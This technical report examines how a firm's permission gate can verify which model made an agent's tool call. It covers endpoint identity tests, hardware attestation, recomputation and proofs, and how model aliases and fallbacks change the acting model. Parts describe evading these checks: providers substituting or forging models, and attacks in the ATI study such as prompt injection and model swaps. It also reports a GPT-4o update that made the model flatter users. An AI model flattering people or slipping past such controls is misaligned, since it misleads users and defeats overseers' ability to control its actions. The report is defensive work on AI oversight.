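For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the text. At the lowest temperature, a model gives most prompts the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and the output switches between them. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The auditor finds these prompts by sending many short candidates three times each, then resends them on a schedule. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

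Both methods detect a change but don't identify its cause, which may be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware. They also rely on the starting point being correct. If the endpoint was already serving Model B on the first day, it can pass every later check by continuing to serve Model B.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes SUMMARK, which, unlike the methods so far, needs the provider's help. It uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services show next to the answer. A trusted auditor assigns each model a secret set of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts them to check whether a summary fits the claimed model.

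Unlike the other tests, this one can judge a single response. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, it caught on average 99.9% of substituted summaries for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for code. The models were small (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). A bilingual rewrite of the mathematics summaries cut the average detection rate to 79%. When a substitute was trained to imitate marked summaries, up to 63% of its forgeries passed, depending on the pair of models.

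The larger problem for a permission gate is that SUMMARK tests the summary and not the answer. A provider could have Model A write the summary and Model B write the tool call. The summary would pass, and the gate would attribute Model B's deploy request to Model A.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose an endpoint sends 1% of requests, chosen at random, to a substitute. The firm makes 200 checks at random times, and any substituted answer would be instantly recognizable. The probability that all 200 checks reach the genuine model is

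0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The firm would therefore miss the substitution about 13% of the time, even if every check identified the model correctly. It would need 459 checks to bring the miss rate below 1%.

Real tests can't detect every substituted answer. The probability that m checks all miss the substitution is (1 − εq)ᵐ, where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute and q is the chance of detecting one of its answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin use this expression to plan their audits. If q is one half, the firm in the example would miss the substitution 37% of the time.

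The formula also assumes that one recognized answer is enough to flag an endpoint, but genuine models sometimes produce odd answers too. In Mei and colleagues' audits of 200 answers, the threshold was five to eight outliers, depending on the model and settings. If a substitute supplied 1% of the answers, that would be only two of the 200 on average, so the endpoint would usually pass.

These checks are even weaker against an attacker who falsifies only deployment calls. Making the checks look like deployment calls would help, but only if the attacker couldn't tell the two apart.

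### How a permission gate can use the results

The gate has to decide whether one tool call may run now. A test of 200 or 1,000 earlier answers gives evidence about the endpoint's usual behavior, but the next call may be an exception. If the firm makes 500 unattended deployments a year through the endpoint in the example, a different model will choose about five of them, and the test results will not show which five. Running another test before each deployment would not solve this, because the provider can route the next request differently from the test requests.

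These tests still help the firm decide which providers to consider. The firm could require an endpoint to pass an identity test before the exception for Model A version 2 can apply there, and repeat the test regularly with new prompts. The tests should use the same account and server address as the agent's own requests, since a provider may treat customers or regions differently. A pass should expire, so that the exception lapses if testing stops.

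A failed test should suspend the exception immediately, so that the gate sends deployments to an engineer until someone finds the cause. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year at an honest endpoint. Repeating the test with new samples will clear most chance alarms, but not those caused by an honest change of settings, because the settings will still be different. In that case, the firm has to ask the provider what changed and consider whether Model A's track record covers the new configuration.

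A failed test is enough reason to require approval, but letting a particular deployment run unattended requires evidence tied to the computation that produced the tool call, which a passed test does not provide.

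## Proving which model ran

Evidence of which model made a particular tool call must come from the machine that ran the model, or from someone who repeats or checks its computation. There are four main kinds of evidence, and those that prove more usually require more resources.

| Evidence | What the firm has to trust | Whether it covers one particular tool call |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's signature on a hash of the weights | The publisher's key and the machine that loads the files | No, only the files |
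| Hardware attestation | The chip makers and the measured software | Yes, if the server also signs a record of each reply |
| Recomputation | The firm's own machine and its copy of the weights | Only if the firm recomputes that call |
| A zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Yes |

### Signed weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different string. A publisher can hash a model's files and sign the result, so anyone who downloads them can check that they match the release. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a standard format that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list, which can cover configuration files as well as weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of a free tool for signing and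 checking models. The user specifies whose signature to expect, so the tool would catch the attack in which a stranger takes over an abandoned account name and uploads different weights.

NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up the signature check manually when a server downloads a model. Many publishers sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that the unsigned files often include the templates that format a conversation for the model, so someone could change them without invalidating the signature.

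Hashing adds no work to each call, because the server does it once, when it loads the model. It can still be slow, since the largest models exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving the work to GPUs for this reason, and notes that every transformation of a model requires a new hash and signature. Quantization is one such transformation, so a publisher's signature on the original weights does not cover a quantized copy made later, as the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) suggests.

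A signature also doesn't show what the server did after checking the files. The server could verify Model A and then answer with Model B. If the firm owns the server, its ordinary security controls can address this. If someone else owns it, the firm needs evidence from the hardware.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. Recent Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs can together run a whole language model inside one. For example, the firm could rent a cloud server with this hardware to run Model A version 2.

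1. **Loading.** The processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud operator never has.
2. **Measuring the software.** The processor hashes the software it loads, including the program that will serve the model.
3. **Measuring the weights.** The serving program hashes the weights and adds the result to the evidence.
4. **Challenging.** The firm's gate sends a new random number, so nobody can reply with an old report.
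5. **Signing.** The processor signs a report containing both hashes, the random number and the key for the encrypted connection. The GPU signs a report of its own.
6. **Comparing.** The gate checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, that the random number is the one it sent, and that both hashes are on its approved list.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why the connection key belongs in the report. Without the key, a dishonest server could pass on a genuine report from another machine and then answer the requests itself.

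The hardware measures the serving program, and the program measures the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) points out that the firm can trust the hash of the weights only because it can inspect the program that computed it. If a flaw let the program load a second model later, its report could still look correct.

These steps identify a server but don't show that a particular tool call came from it. For each call, *KNOX* (2026) adds a record that links the hash of the weights to the exact input and output. The gate can compare the tool call it received with the output in that record. If a substitute model had produced the call, no valid record would link it to Model A's weights.

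According to Cai and colleagues, attestation moves trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. This is usually an improvement, because Intel and NVIDIA gain nothing from a reseller's savings. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review from August 2026, notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 GPU protects against, and a cloud operator has physical access to the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also notes that the attestation report describes the software at launch. An attacker who later exploited a bug in the serving program might change its behaviour without changing the measurement.

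The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on how well the operator configures the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with it on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Unmodified serving software lost 30% to 40% in some configurations, mainly because encryption slows communication between the processor and the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also found almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations, but the same serving software lost about 10% on one NVIDIA card and 26% on a much faster one. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long startup or attestation takes, which would matter if the gate requested a new report before every deployment.

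### Recomputing the output

If the firm has its own copy of the weights, it can run the same input through it and compare the outputs. Exact comparison failed when Cai and colleagues tried it on commercial services, because machines round numbers differently. Newer methods either allow for these differences or reproduce them.

*DiFR* tolerates them. A model's random choice of tokens depends on a starting number called the seed. When the provider and the checker use the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match. For each token, the method computes

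δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here t* is the provider's token and t̂ is the one the checker would have chosen. ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, T is the temperature, and g is the random noise that the seed produces. If the tokens match, δ is zero. A small δ suggests a rounding difference, while a large one means the checker's model ranked another token clearly above the provider's.

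With 300 tokens, this method separated a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. It creates no extra work for the provider. The checker can process the finished text in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. Small changes to settings are harder to catch, especially when the provider and the checker use different GPUs.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) exactly reproduced the rounding in a model's calculations. The checker has to know the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, how the provider split the model across GPUs, and how many requests the server processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya also used an ordinary processor to predict the exact results of four types of NVIDIA GPU, so a checker may not need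 the same hardware. The main exception was some software for quantized weights that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. An earlier approach, which made results independent of how many requests the server handled at once, reduced throughput by about 20%.

The firm could use recomputation only for deployments. Its gate would hold each deployment call, run the session through the firm's own copy of Model A version 2, and release the call only if the tokens match. Even if Model B wrote the call, a match would show that Model A would have made the same call from the same conversation. The check has to include the model's earlier replies, because they shape the final request. It should also require an exact match of the call, since one different token could name a different branch to deploy. With 500 deployments a year, this would take much less computing than running all the agent's work in-house,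 though a firm with the weights and a suitable GPU might still find it simpler to run the model itself.

For a closed model, only the provider can do the recomputation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. An auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after the answers arrive, so the provider cannot prepare for an audit. In CommitLLM, designed by Carrone and co-authors, the provider records evidence as it serves each request, which slows serving by 12% to 14%. A routine check of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. If the auditor checks only a sample, the other calls remain unproved, as with the statistical tests in the previous section.

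Some more efficient schemes compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity instead of its choice of tokens. *DiFR* notes that a provider can get around these by producing the text by any means, then running the right model over it to generate a matching fingerprint. The fingerprint therefore proves only that Model A processed the deployment call, which Model B may have written.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

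A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that input. The firm can check the proof without trusting the provider's hardware.

Producing the proof is much harder than checking it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the provider must account for every intermediate value in the model, in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed for. They tested zkLLM, one of the main systems, on a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and proving the layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. With an input of 2,048 tokens, proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

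Newer systems are faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, and checking took at most 3.7 seconds. In August 2026 the company Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one GPU. At that speed, proofs could be practical for occasional high-risk calls. But the system could handle at most about 16,000 tokens of context, which is short for a long coding session. According to noze, Attestable had also not named its proof system, so outsiders could not analyse how hard a proof would be to forge.

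*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that checks only a sample of the model's internal values, which makes it faster but less certain. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The method's security depends partly on the assumption that different models produce sufficiently different internal values.

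Even a full proof may not show that the model that ran is the one the firm tested. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the weights to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, so the proof covers a quantized copy, which is strictly a different model from the one with the track record. In the public version of zkLLM that they tested, altered weights still passed verification because the software did not tie the weights' values to the claim. A proof that does tie them still identifies only the weights the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that those weights need not be a known reference model or do the work that their advertised size implies. The firm therefore needs to know that the commitment belongs to the model it tested.

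### The Agent Trust Infrastructure study

In a study of agent identity, Nguyen and Husain (November 2026) tested a system that checks the model before an agent acts. The system, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), records each agent's approved model, its approved tools and a hash of its system prompt. Just before the agent's model runs, ATI compares the current setup with this record and refuses the request if anything differs.

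The simulation had eight organizations, each with five agents that handled student records. Nguyen and Husain ran most attacks 75 times, three times for each combination of five agent models and five wordings. A panel of five judge models decided whether the system had stopped the attack. The researchers added the checks one group at a time. The table shows the percentage of attempts the system stopped for four of the 14 attacks.

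| Attack | No checks | Keys | Keys and certificates | Keys, certificates and approved setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Replace a tool with a poisoned version | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| Edit the system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 |
| Hide instructions in data (prompt injection) | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 |

The two middle figures for the edited prompt are inferences from how the checks work, not measurements.

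In the first attack, someone switched the registrar's agent to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The key check tested whether the request was signed with the right private key. The certificate check tested whether a recognized authority had issued a current certificate for that key, organization and role. The key and certificate belong to the agent, not to its model, so the swap affected neither check.

With no checks in place, 27% of the attempts that used an edited system prompt still failed because some models refused to follow it. Swapping the model didn't introduce any suspicious instructions for them to refuse.

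The protection had very little effect on speed or ordinary tasks. All of ATI's checks for one request took about 174 microseconds, of which comparing the model and tools with the approved record took 0.2 microseconds. Ordinary tasks succeeded 92% of the time with every check on and 91% with none. With all its defences, including rules on individual tool calls, ATI stopped 84% of attacks overall, up from 43%.

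The perfect score against model swaps is weak evidence about remote systems because the simulation ran in one process and, in the released software, a compromised host could falsify its report. Hardware attestation could address this, but Nguyen and Husain did not build it.

The simulation also checked the setup only once, when a request arrived. If the first agent passed the work to a second, ATI did not check the second agent's model. ATI identified the approved tool by its module and function names, so a change to the code that kept both names might have passed. A firm adopting this design should check every agent in the chain and hash the tool's code.

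### What to measure

The attacks on ATI show why a hash of the weights is not enough. An agent's behaviour depends on several components, and they usually run on different machines.

| Component | Where it usually is | What a hash of the base weights would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider's server | Nothing, if the server hashes the copy it runs |
| Adapters, small sets of add-on weights | The provider's server | New behaviour added without changing the base files |
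| System prompt | The harness, though a reseller can add text | Changed instructions |
| Tools | The harness or separate tool servers | A tool that does something other than its description |
| Harness | The firm's own machine | Changed permissions, or tool calls altered after the model wrote them |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers the base weights and an adapter with a single hash, and separately links the system prompt, inputs and output. Including the adapter in the hash is sensible because an adapter can change a model as much as further training can. The server should also be unable to load another adapter after it computes the hash.

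The provider's attestation can't cover the firm's harness, so the firm has to measure that itself. If the provider's record of each call includes a hash of the full input, the firm can also check the prompt by comparing that hash with a hash of what it sent. A difference would show that a reseller had added or removed instructions.

### How exact the match should be

An exact hash changes with every update, even a harmless one such as correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt or inserting today's date. The exception for Model A version 2 would then lapse even though nothing important had changed. If this happened every week, administrators would probably start approving new hashes without looking at them, just as people stop reading approval requests.

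A looser rule avoids these interruptions but lets in models and prompts that nobody has reviewed. If the gate accepts any weights with the vendor's signature, it also accepts version 3 and any old release with a known weakness. If it accepts any prompt that contains the firm's standard instructions, an attacker can add their own instructions after them.

*Attestable Audit* proposes certifying a property of the weights instead of requiring one exact hash. A protected machine could run a benchmark for resistance to prompt injection and certify the score without revealing the weights. A gate could then accept any model above a certain score, including models released after the administrator wrote the rule. However, a model may do well on the benchmark and still perform badly in deployment.

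For an exception as large as unattended deployment, the firm should match the weights and adapters exactly, because they change rarely and a small change can matter. It could hash the fixed part of the system prompt separately from fields such as the date, as long as the harness strictly limits what those fields can contain. It could also keep a list of reviewed versions of the harness and tools. When a hash isn't on the list, the gate should refer it to an engineer, who could approve a harmless update in a few minutes.

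### What providers of closed models offer

Customers of the major closed models do not appear to have access to any of these proofs today. According to noze's August review, a customer had no way to verify cryptographically which weights produced an answer. The review describes what three large companies had made public:

- **Google** uses hardware attestation in Private AI Compute, but its own systems compare the measurements with internal reference values.
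- **Anthropic** published a design with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025 and described it as an early research sketch.
- **Amazon Bedrock** can log each request and reply if the customer turns logging on. The log shows that a call took place, but not which weights answered it.

A provider could offer much more evidence without revealing its weights. The firm only needs to know that the weights behind today's deployment call are the same ones that produced Model A's track record. An unchanged hash or commitment would show this, as long as reliable evidence tied it to each call. For hardware attestation, the provider would also have to let customers or an independent auditor inspect the serving software, since that software reports the hash.

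Until a provider offers this, a firm that wants proof has to run an open model on its own machines or on rented hardware that supports attestation. With a closed model, the exception for Model A version 2 depends on the provider's statement of which model ran, supported by contracts and outside tests.

### When the right model does harm

Even a perfect proof shows only that certain weights produced a certain output from a certain input. Like an attestation, it stays valid if prompt injection leads Model A version 2 to deploy unreviewed code. In the ATI study, the system stopped prompt injection about 52% of the time with or without checking the approved setup. A proof would also be valid for weights that contained hidden harmful behaviour from the start.

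The earlier invented failure rates give a rough idea of what a proof is worth. Suppose Model A causes harm in one of 1,000 deployments and Model B in one of 50, and the provider sends 1% of calls to Model B at random. The chance of harm per deployment is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00119

A perfect proof would let the gate catch every substitution and send it to an engineer. If the engineer stopped every harmful one, the chance of harm from unattended deployments would fall by about 17%, to 0.00099. With random substitution at this rate, the other 83% or so of the risk comes from Model A itself. The proof would help much more against an attacker who replaced the model only for deployments.

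## Model changes behind an unchanged name

The model behind a name can change without any attack or fraud. Vendors point aliases to new releases, harnesses switch to backup models, and hosts change how they run the weights. These changes are usually deliberate and often documented, but a permission rule that names the old model may still match after the change.

### One alias, several models

In Claude Code's November 2026 documentation, the alias `opus` refers to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. The table combines Anthropic's list of aliases with the lists of models that can use auto mode on each provider.

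| Where the model runs | `opus` | `sonnet` | `haiku` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Opus 5.5: auto mode | Sonnet 5.5: auto mode | Haiku 5.5: unclear |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Opus 5.5: auto mode | Sonnet 4.6: auto mode | Haiku 4.5: no |
| Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Opus 5.5: auto mode | Sonnet 4.5: no | Haiku 4.5: no |
| Microsoft Foundry | Opus 4.6: no | Sonnet 4.5: no | Haiku 4.5: no |

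The first two rows rely on the September list, which includes no Haiku model, so it doesn't settle the case of Haiku 5.5.

On Foundry, none of the three aliases resolves to a model that can use auto mode. A session set to `opus` there starts in Manual mode, while the same setting on Anthropic's API normally starts an interactive session in auto mode. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would both be eligible for auto mode on Anthropic's API.

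The model an alias selects also depends on the version of Claude Code, so two employees on the same provider can get different models if one updates later than the other. On Bedrock, `opus` selected Opus 4.6 until version 2.1.207 changed it to Opus 4.8. Later versions changed it to Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5.

The move to Opus 4.8 also changed permissions on Bedrock, because Opus 4.8 could use auto mode there and Opus 4.6 could not. The same release removed the special setting that Anthropic had required for auto mode on Bedrock. Version 2.1.283 then made auto mode the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every provider. A Bedrock user who had chosen `opus` and never set a permission mode therefore went from having no auto mode to starting in it by installing updates.

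Choosing an exact version doesn't always prevent the model from changing. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 the default Fable model and changed users' saved choices of Fable 5.1 to the alias `fable`. The change applied immediately on the Pro and Max plans, and on Team and Enterprise plans once the organization allowed it. Users could switch back by naming Fable 5.1. Anthropic had earlier converted saved choices of Fable 5 the same way in users' own settings, but not in project or managed settings. A firm should therefore keep the model name for a permission in settings that administrators control.

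A session can also change models when it resumes. On Anthropic's API, a resumed session usually keeps its model, but if the user's setting is `haiku`, a session saved on Haiku 4.5 can resume on Haiku 5.5. On Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, Claude Code chooses a model from the current settings instead of restoring the saved one. A gate that checks the model at the start of a session should check it again when the session resumes.

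### After a safety classifier flags a request

Anthropic's newest models run with safety classifiers that screen mostly for cybersecurity and biology content. These are separate from the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. When a safety classifier flags a request, Claude Code can re-run it on an older model. Cybersecurity requests flagged on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests flagged on Sonnet 5.5 go to Sonnet 5, and flagged biology requests are refused.

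The main session then stays on the older model until someone switches it back. Even an ordinary first request can trigger the fallback, because it also includes the project's instructions and the state of its repository. Anthropic warns that work on offensive security often triggers a fallback on the first request. A bug report that quotes exploit code could plausibly do the same.

Suppose the firm lets Opus 5.5 deploy without approval. An engineer starts a session on Opus 5.5 and asks it to fix the login page. A classifier flags the second request in the session, and Opus 4.8 does the rest of the work, including the deployment.

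- **A gate that checked only at the start** still has Opus 5.5 on record. It lets Opus 4.8 deploy without approval, and continues to do so until the session ends.
- **A gate that checks every call** finds Opus 4.8 from the re-run request onward and sends the deployment to the engineer. If the engineer switches back to Opus 5.5, the exception applies again.

The firm could give Opus 4.8 its own exception, but the model's track record might not apply after a fallback. Effort level controls how much a model reasons, and Claude Code keeps the level of the flagged request. Opus 5.5 normally runs at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high, so after a fallback from Opus 5.5's default setting, Opus 4.8 runs at medium and reasons less than in an ordinary session.

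For auto mode, the two gates would usually give the same result, because the standard fallback models are all on the lists. On the major clouds, however, an administrator can choose which Opus model takes over. If that is Opus 4.6 with its optional long context window, a Fable session in auto mode could move to a model that isn't on the cloud list. Anthropic's page on fallback doesn't say whether the session would then leave auto mode.

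The documentation is also inconsistent about blocked models. According to the model configuration page, a flagged request ends in a refusal if the organization's allowlist excludes the fallback model. But the changelog for 30 October 2026 describes a retry on another model when the organization's settings allow only an older Opus model, or none. On 27 October, Anthropic had extended fallback to model names Claude Code doesn't recognize, such as custom deployment names.

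The firm shouldn't rely on the allowlist to stop these switches until it has tested what its own version does. It can turn off automatic fallback or choose the setting that requires confirmation before a switch. With that setting, a flagged request ends in a refusal when nobody is there to answer. For a session that can deploy without approval, a refusal is safer than an unexpected change of model.

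### When a model is overloaded

Claude Code can also switch models when the current one is overloaded or unavailable. A user or administrator lists up to three backup models, and Claude Code tries them in order. The switch lasts for one turn, and the next message goes to the original model first. But a turn continues until the agent finishes its response, which can take many tool calls. A backup model could fix a bug, run the tests and deploy the result before the turn ends.

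The example fallback list in Anthropic's documentation has Sonnet 5 and then Haiku 4.5, which cannot use auto mode on any provider. If a session in auto mode fell back to Haiku 4.5, a gate that checked only at the start would let Haiku act in auto mode for the whole turn. A gate that checked each call would return the session to Manual mode until the turn ended, which would probably stop the work in an unattended run. Anthropic's page on fallback doesn't explain which of these Claude Code does.

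When a subagent's model is unavailable, the subagent continues on a backup model, but the main session's model stays the same. A gate that looked up the session's model would then identify the wrong model for the subagent, even if it checked every call, so the gate has to look up the model that produced the call.

A firm that wanted to build such a gate in Claude Code would probably use hooks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can block it. Claude Code passes the hook the tool's name, its input and the effort level, but not which model made the call. The PreModelSwitch hook runs only for requested switches. When Claude Code falls back to another model on its own, only the PostModelSwitch hook runs, after the change.

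The firm could have the PostModelSwitch hook record the current model and the PreToolUse hook read that record. But PostModelSwitch runs in the background, so a tool call might reach the gate before the record is updated. It also reports only changes to the session's model, so it would miss a subagent's switch to a backup model and might miss a replacement that lasts one turn. If Anthropic added the acting model to the input of PreToolUse, the firm could skip most of this work. Without that field, the firm could turn off both kinds of fallback in sessions that can deploy, or require approval for every deployment.

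### Routers that choose a model for each request

Routers routinely switch between models. Claude Code has a simple router called `opusplan`, which uses `opus` to plan a task and `sonnet` to carry it out. On Bedrock, those aliases currently mean Opus 5.5, which can use auto mode, and Sonnet 4.5, which cannot. When a user approves a plan, Claude Code offers to continue in auto mode if the session can use it. The documentation doesn't explain which of the two models this depends on. If it depended on the planning model, Sonnet 4.5 would edit files and run commands under a permission it could not have had in a session of its own.

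GitHub Copilot's router, called auto model selection, chooses among models from different vendors. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot's command-line agent, gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as examples of the models it might use, and warned that the models would change over time. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* describes a version in which one system tracks which models are available and another estimates how complex the task is. According to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), a user's plan and policies also affect the choice.

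A track record for "auto" would be an average over whichever models the router happened to choose. Take the invented failure rates from earlier, with Model A causing harm in one of 1,000 deployments and Model B in one of 50. If the router sends a share w of deployments to Model B, the chance of harm per deployment is

(1 − w) × 0.001 + w × 0.02

At w = 10%, this is 0.0029. If Model A becomes busy and w rises to 50%, it is 0.0105, more than three times as high. Neither model has changed, and the firm's rule still refers to "auto".

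A request's complexity is also an unreliable measure of its risk. A router might reasonably send "Deploy the fix" to a cheap model because the request is short and simple, but the firm may want its most trusted model to handle that step.

If a gate can identify only the router and not the model it selected, it should allow without approval only the actions that every model in the router's pool could take without approval. This set of actions can shrink whenever the vendor adds a model. GitHub's router follows administrators' model settings, so a firm can keep the pool small. The command-line agent also displays which model it used, which helps with later review, but a gate needs the model's name before the tool call runs.

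### Updates and faults under the same name

A product's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Companies have described some of the clearest cases themselves, and these cases involve different parts of the system.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model much more eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Tests before release had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI's account concerned conversation, not tool use, but a model that agrees too readily could also be worse at judging whether a risky instruction makes sense.

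Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in how the company served its models in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the requests already named the right model and the faults were in the software and servers around the weights.

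In March and April 2026, the faults were in the harness. Users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three changes:

- **Effort.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
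- **Memory.** On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **System prompt.** On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it reduced the quality of the model's code. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

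Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models did not cause the quality problems in Claude Code. The problems did not affect Anthropic's API, so while they lasted, Opus 4.6 could behave differently in Claude Code and in another company's harness, though both used the correct model name.

InfoQ (2026) also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. If this one is right, it matters for permissions, because an agent that edits before reading enough seems more likely to change the wrong thing.

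Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its tests and its own staff's use did not reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ, staff were using different builds from the public, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes. Such a drop is hard for anyone to see. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

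(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

tasks before the change and as many after it. A firm with 500 deployments a year would need nearly six years of results on each side. It can run more tests than it makes deployments, but it probably won't notice a change of this size from everyday use. The vendor is better placed to detect it, and Anthropic has promised wider tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, along with more gradual releases.

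### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can serve them under the same name. Some quantize the weights, which is one possible reason the audit of Llama endpoints described earlier flagged some hosts. Hosts can also handle tool calls differently. An open model writes a tool call as text in a format it learned in training, and the host's software turns that text into the structured block a harness expects. If the host formats the conversation differently or misreads the reply, the call may come out malformed or remain ordinary text.

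Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, began publishing comparisons of the model's hosts in September 2025. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends the same requests to each host. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service, and whether the call's input fits the tool's required format. In early results, Moonshot's service returned no malformed calls, while some other hosts returned many. One cause was that hosts gave earlier tool calls in a conversation identifiers that didn't follow Kimi K2's pattern, which could lead the model to write calls that the host's software couldn't read.

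A malformed call normally fails, so it is more of a nuisance than a danger. Differences in *when* a model calls a tool matter more for permissions. If one host's copy acts when the original would have asked a question, the original's track record understates the copy's risk. Moonshot's comparison measures agreement between hosts, not harm, so a firm would still have to test the actions it cares about on the host it plans to use.

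Closed models with the same weights can also run with different instructions and less reasoning because of what an administrator named the deployment. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, turns features on by matching the model's name against known patterns. Custom deployment names on a cloud often don't match, which can leave effort levels and extended thinking off even though the model supports them. Since 27 October 2026, Claude Code has also used a shorter system prompt on the major clouds for names it doesn't recognize. Administrators can correct both problems by declaring the model's features and restoring the full prompt.

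### What a pinned version fixes

Pinning a version prevents the problems that aliases cause. If the firm names Opus 5.5 in full, the name won't refer to Opus 4.6 on Foundry or to the next Opus when it is released. Anthropic advises organizations that use Claude Code through a cloud provider to pin versions before giving it to staff. Without a pin, the built-in default may be a model that the firm's account can't use. Claude Code then falls back to an earlier version on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and returns an error on Foundry.

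A pin covers only the model that the harness tries first, so the firm has to control fallback separately. The serving software can change even with a pin in place, as in the faults of 2025, so the firm still needs the regular endpoint tests described earlier.

The prompt and the default settings belong to the harness, so the firm would have to pin the harness version as well. This would have kept out the instruction of 16 April 2026 until the firm chose to update, but it would also have delayed the repairs, and an old harness misses security fixes. Even a pinned version of Claude Code may not keep every setting the same. Since 26 October 2026, on the major clouds, it has loaded some model settings from a file on Anthropic's servers unless an administrator turns this off.

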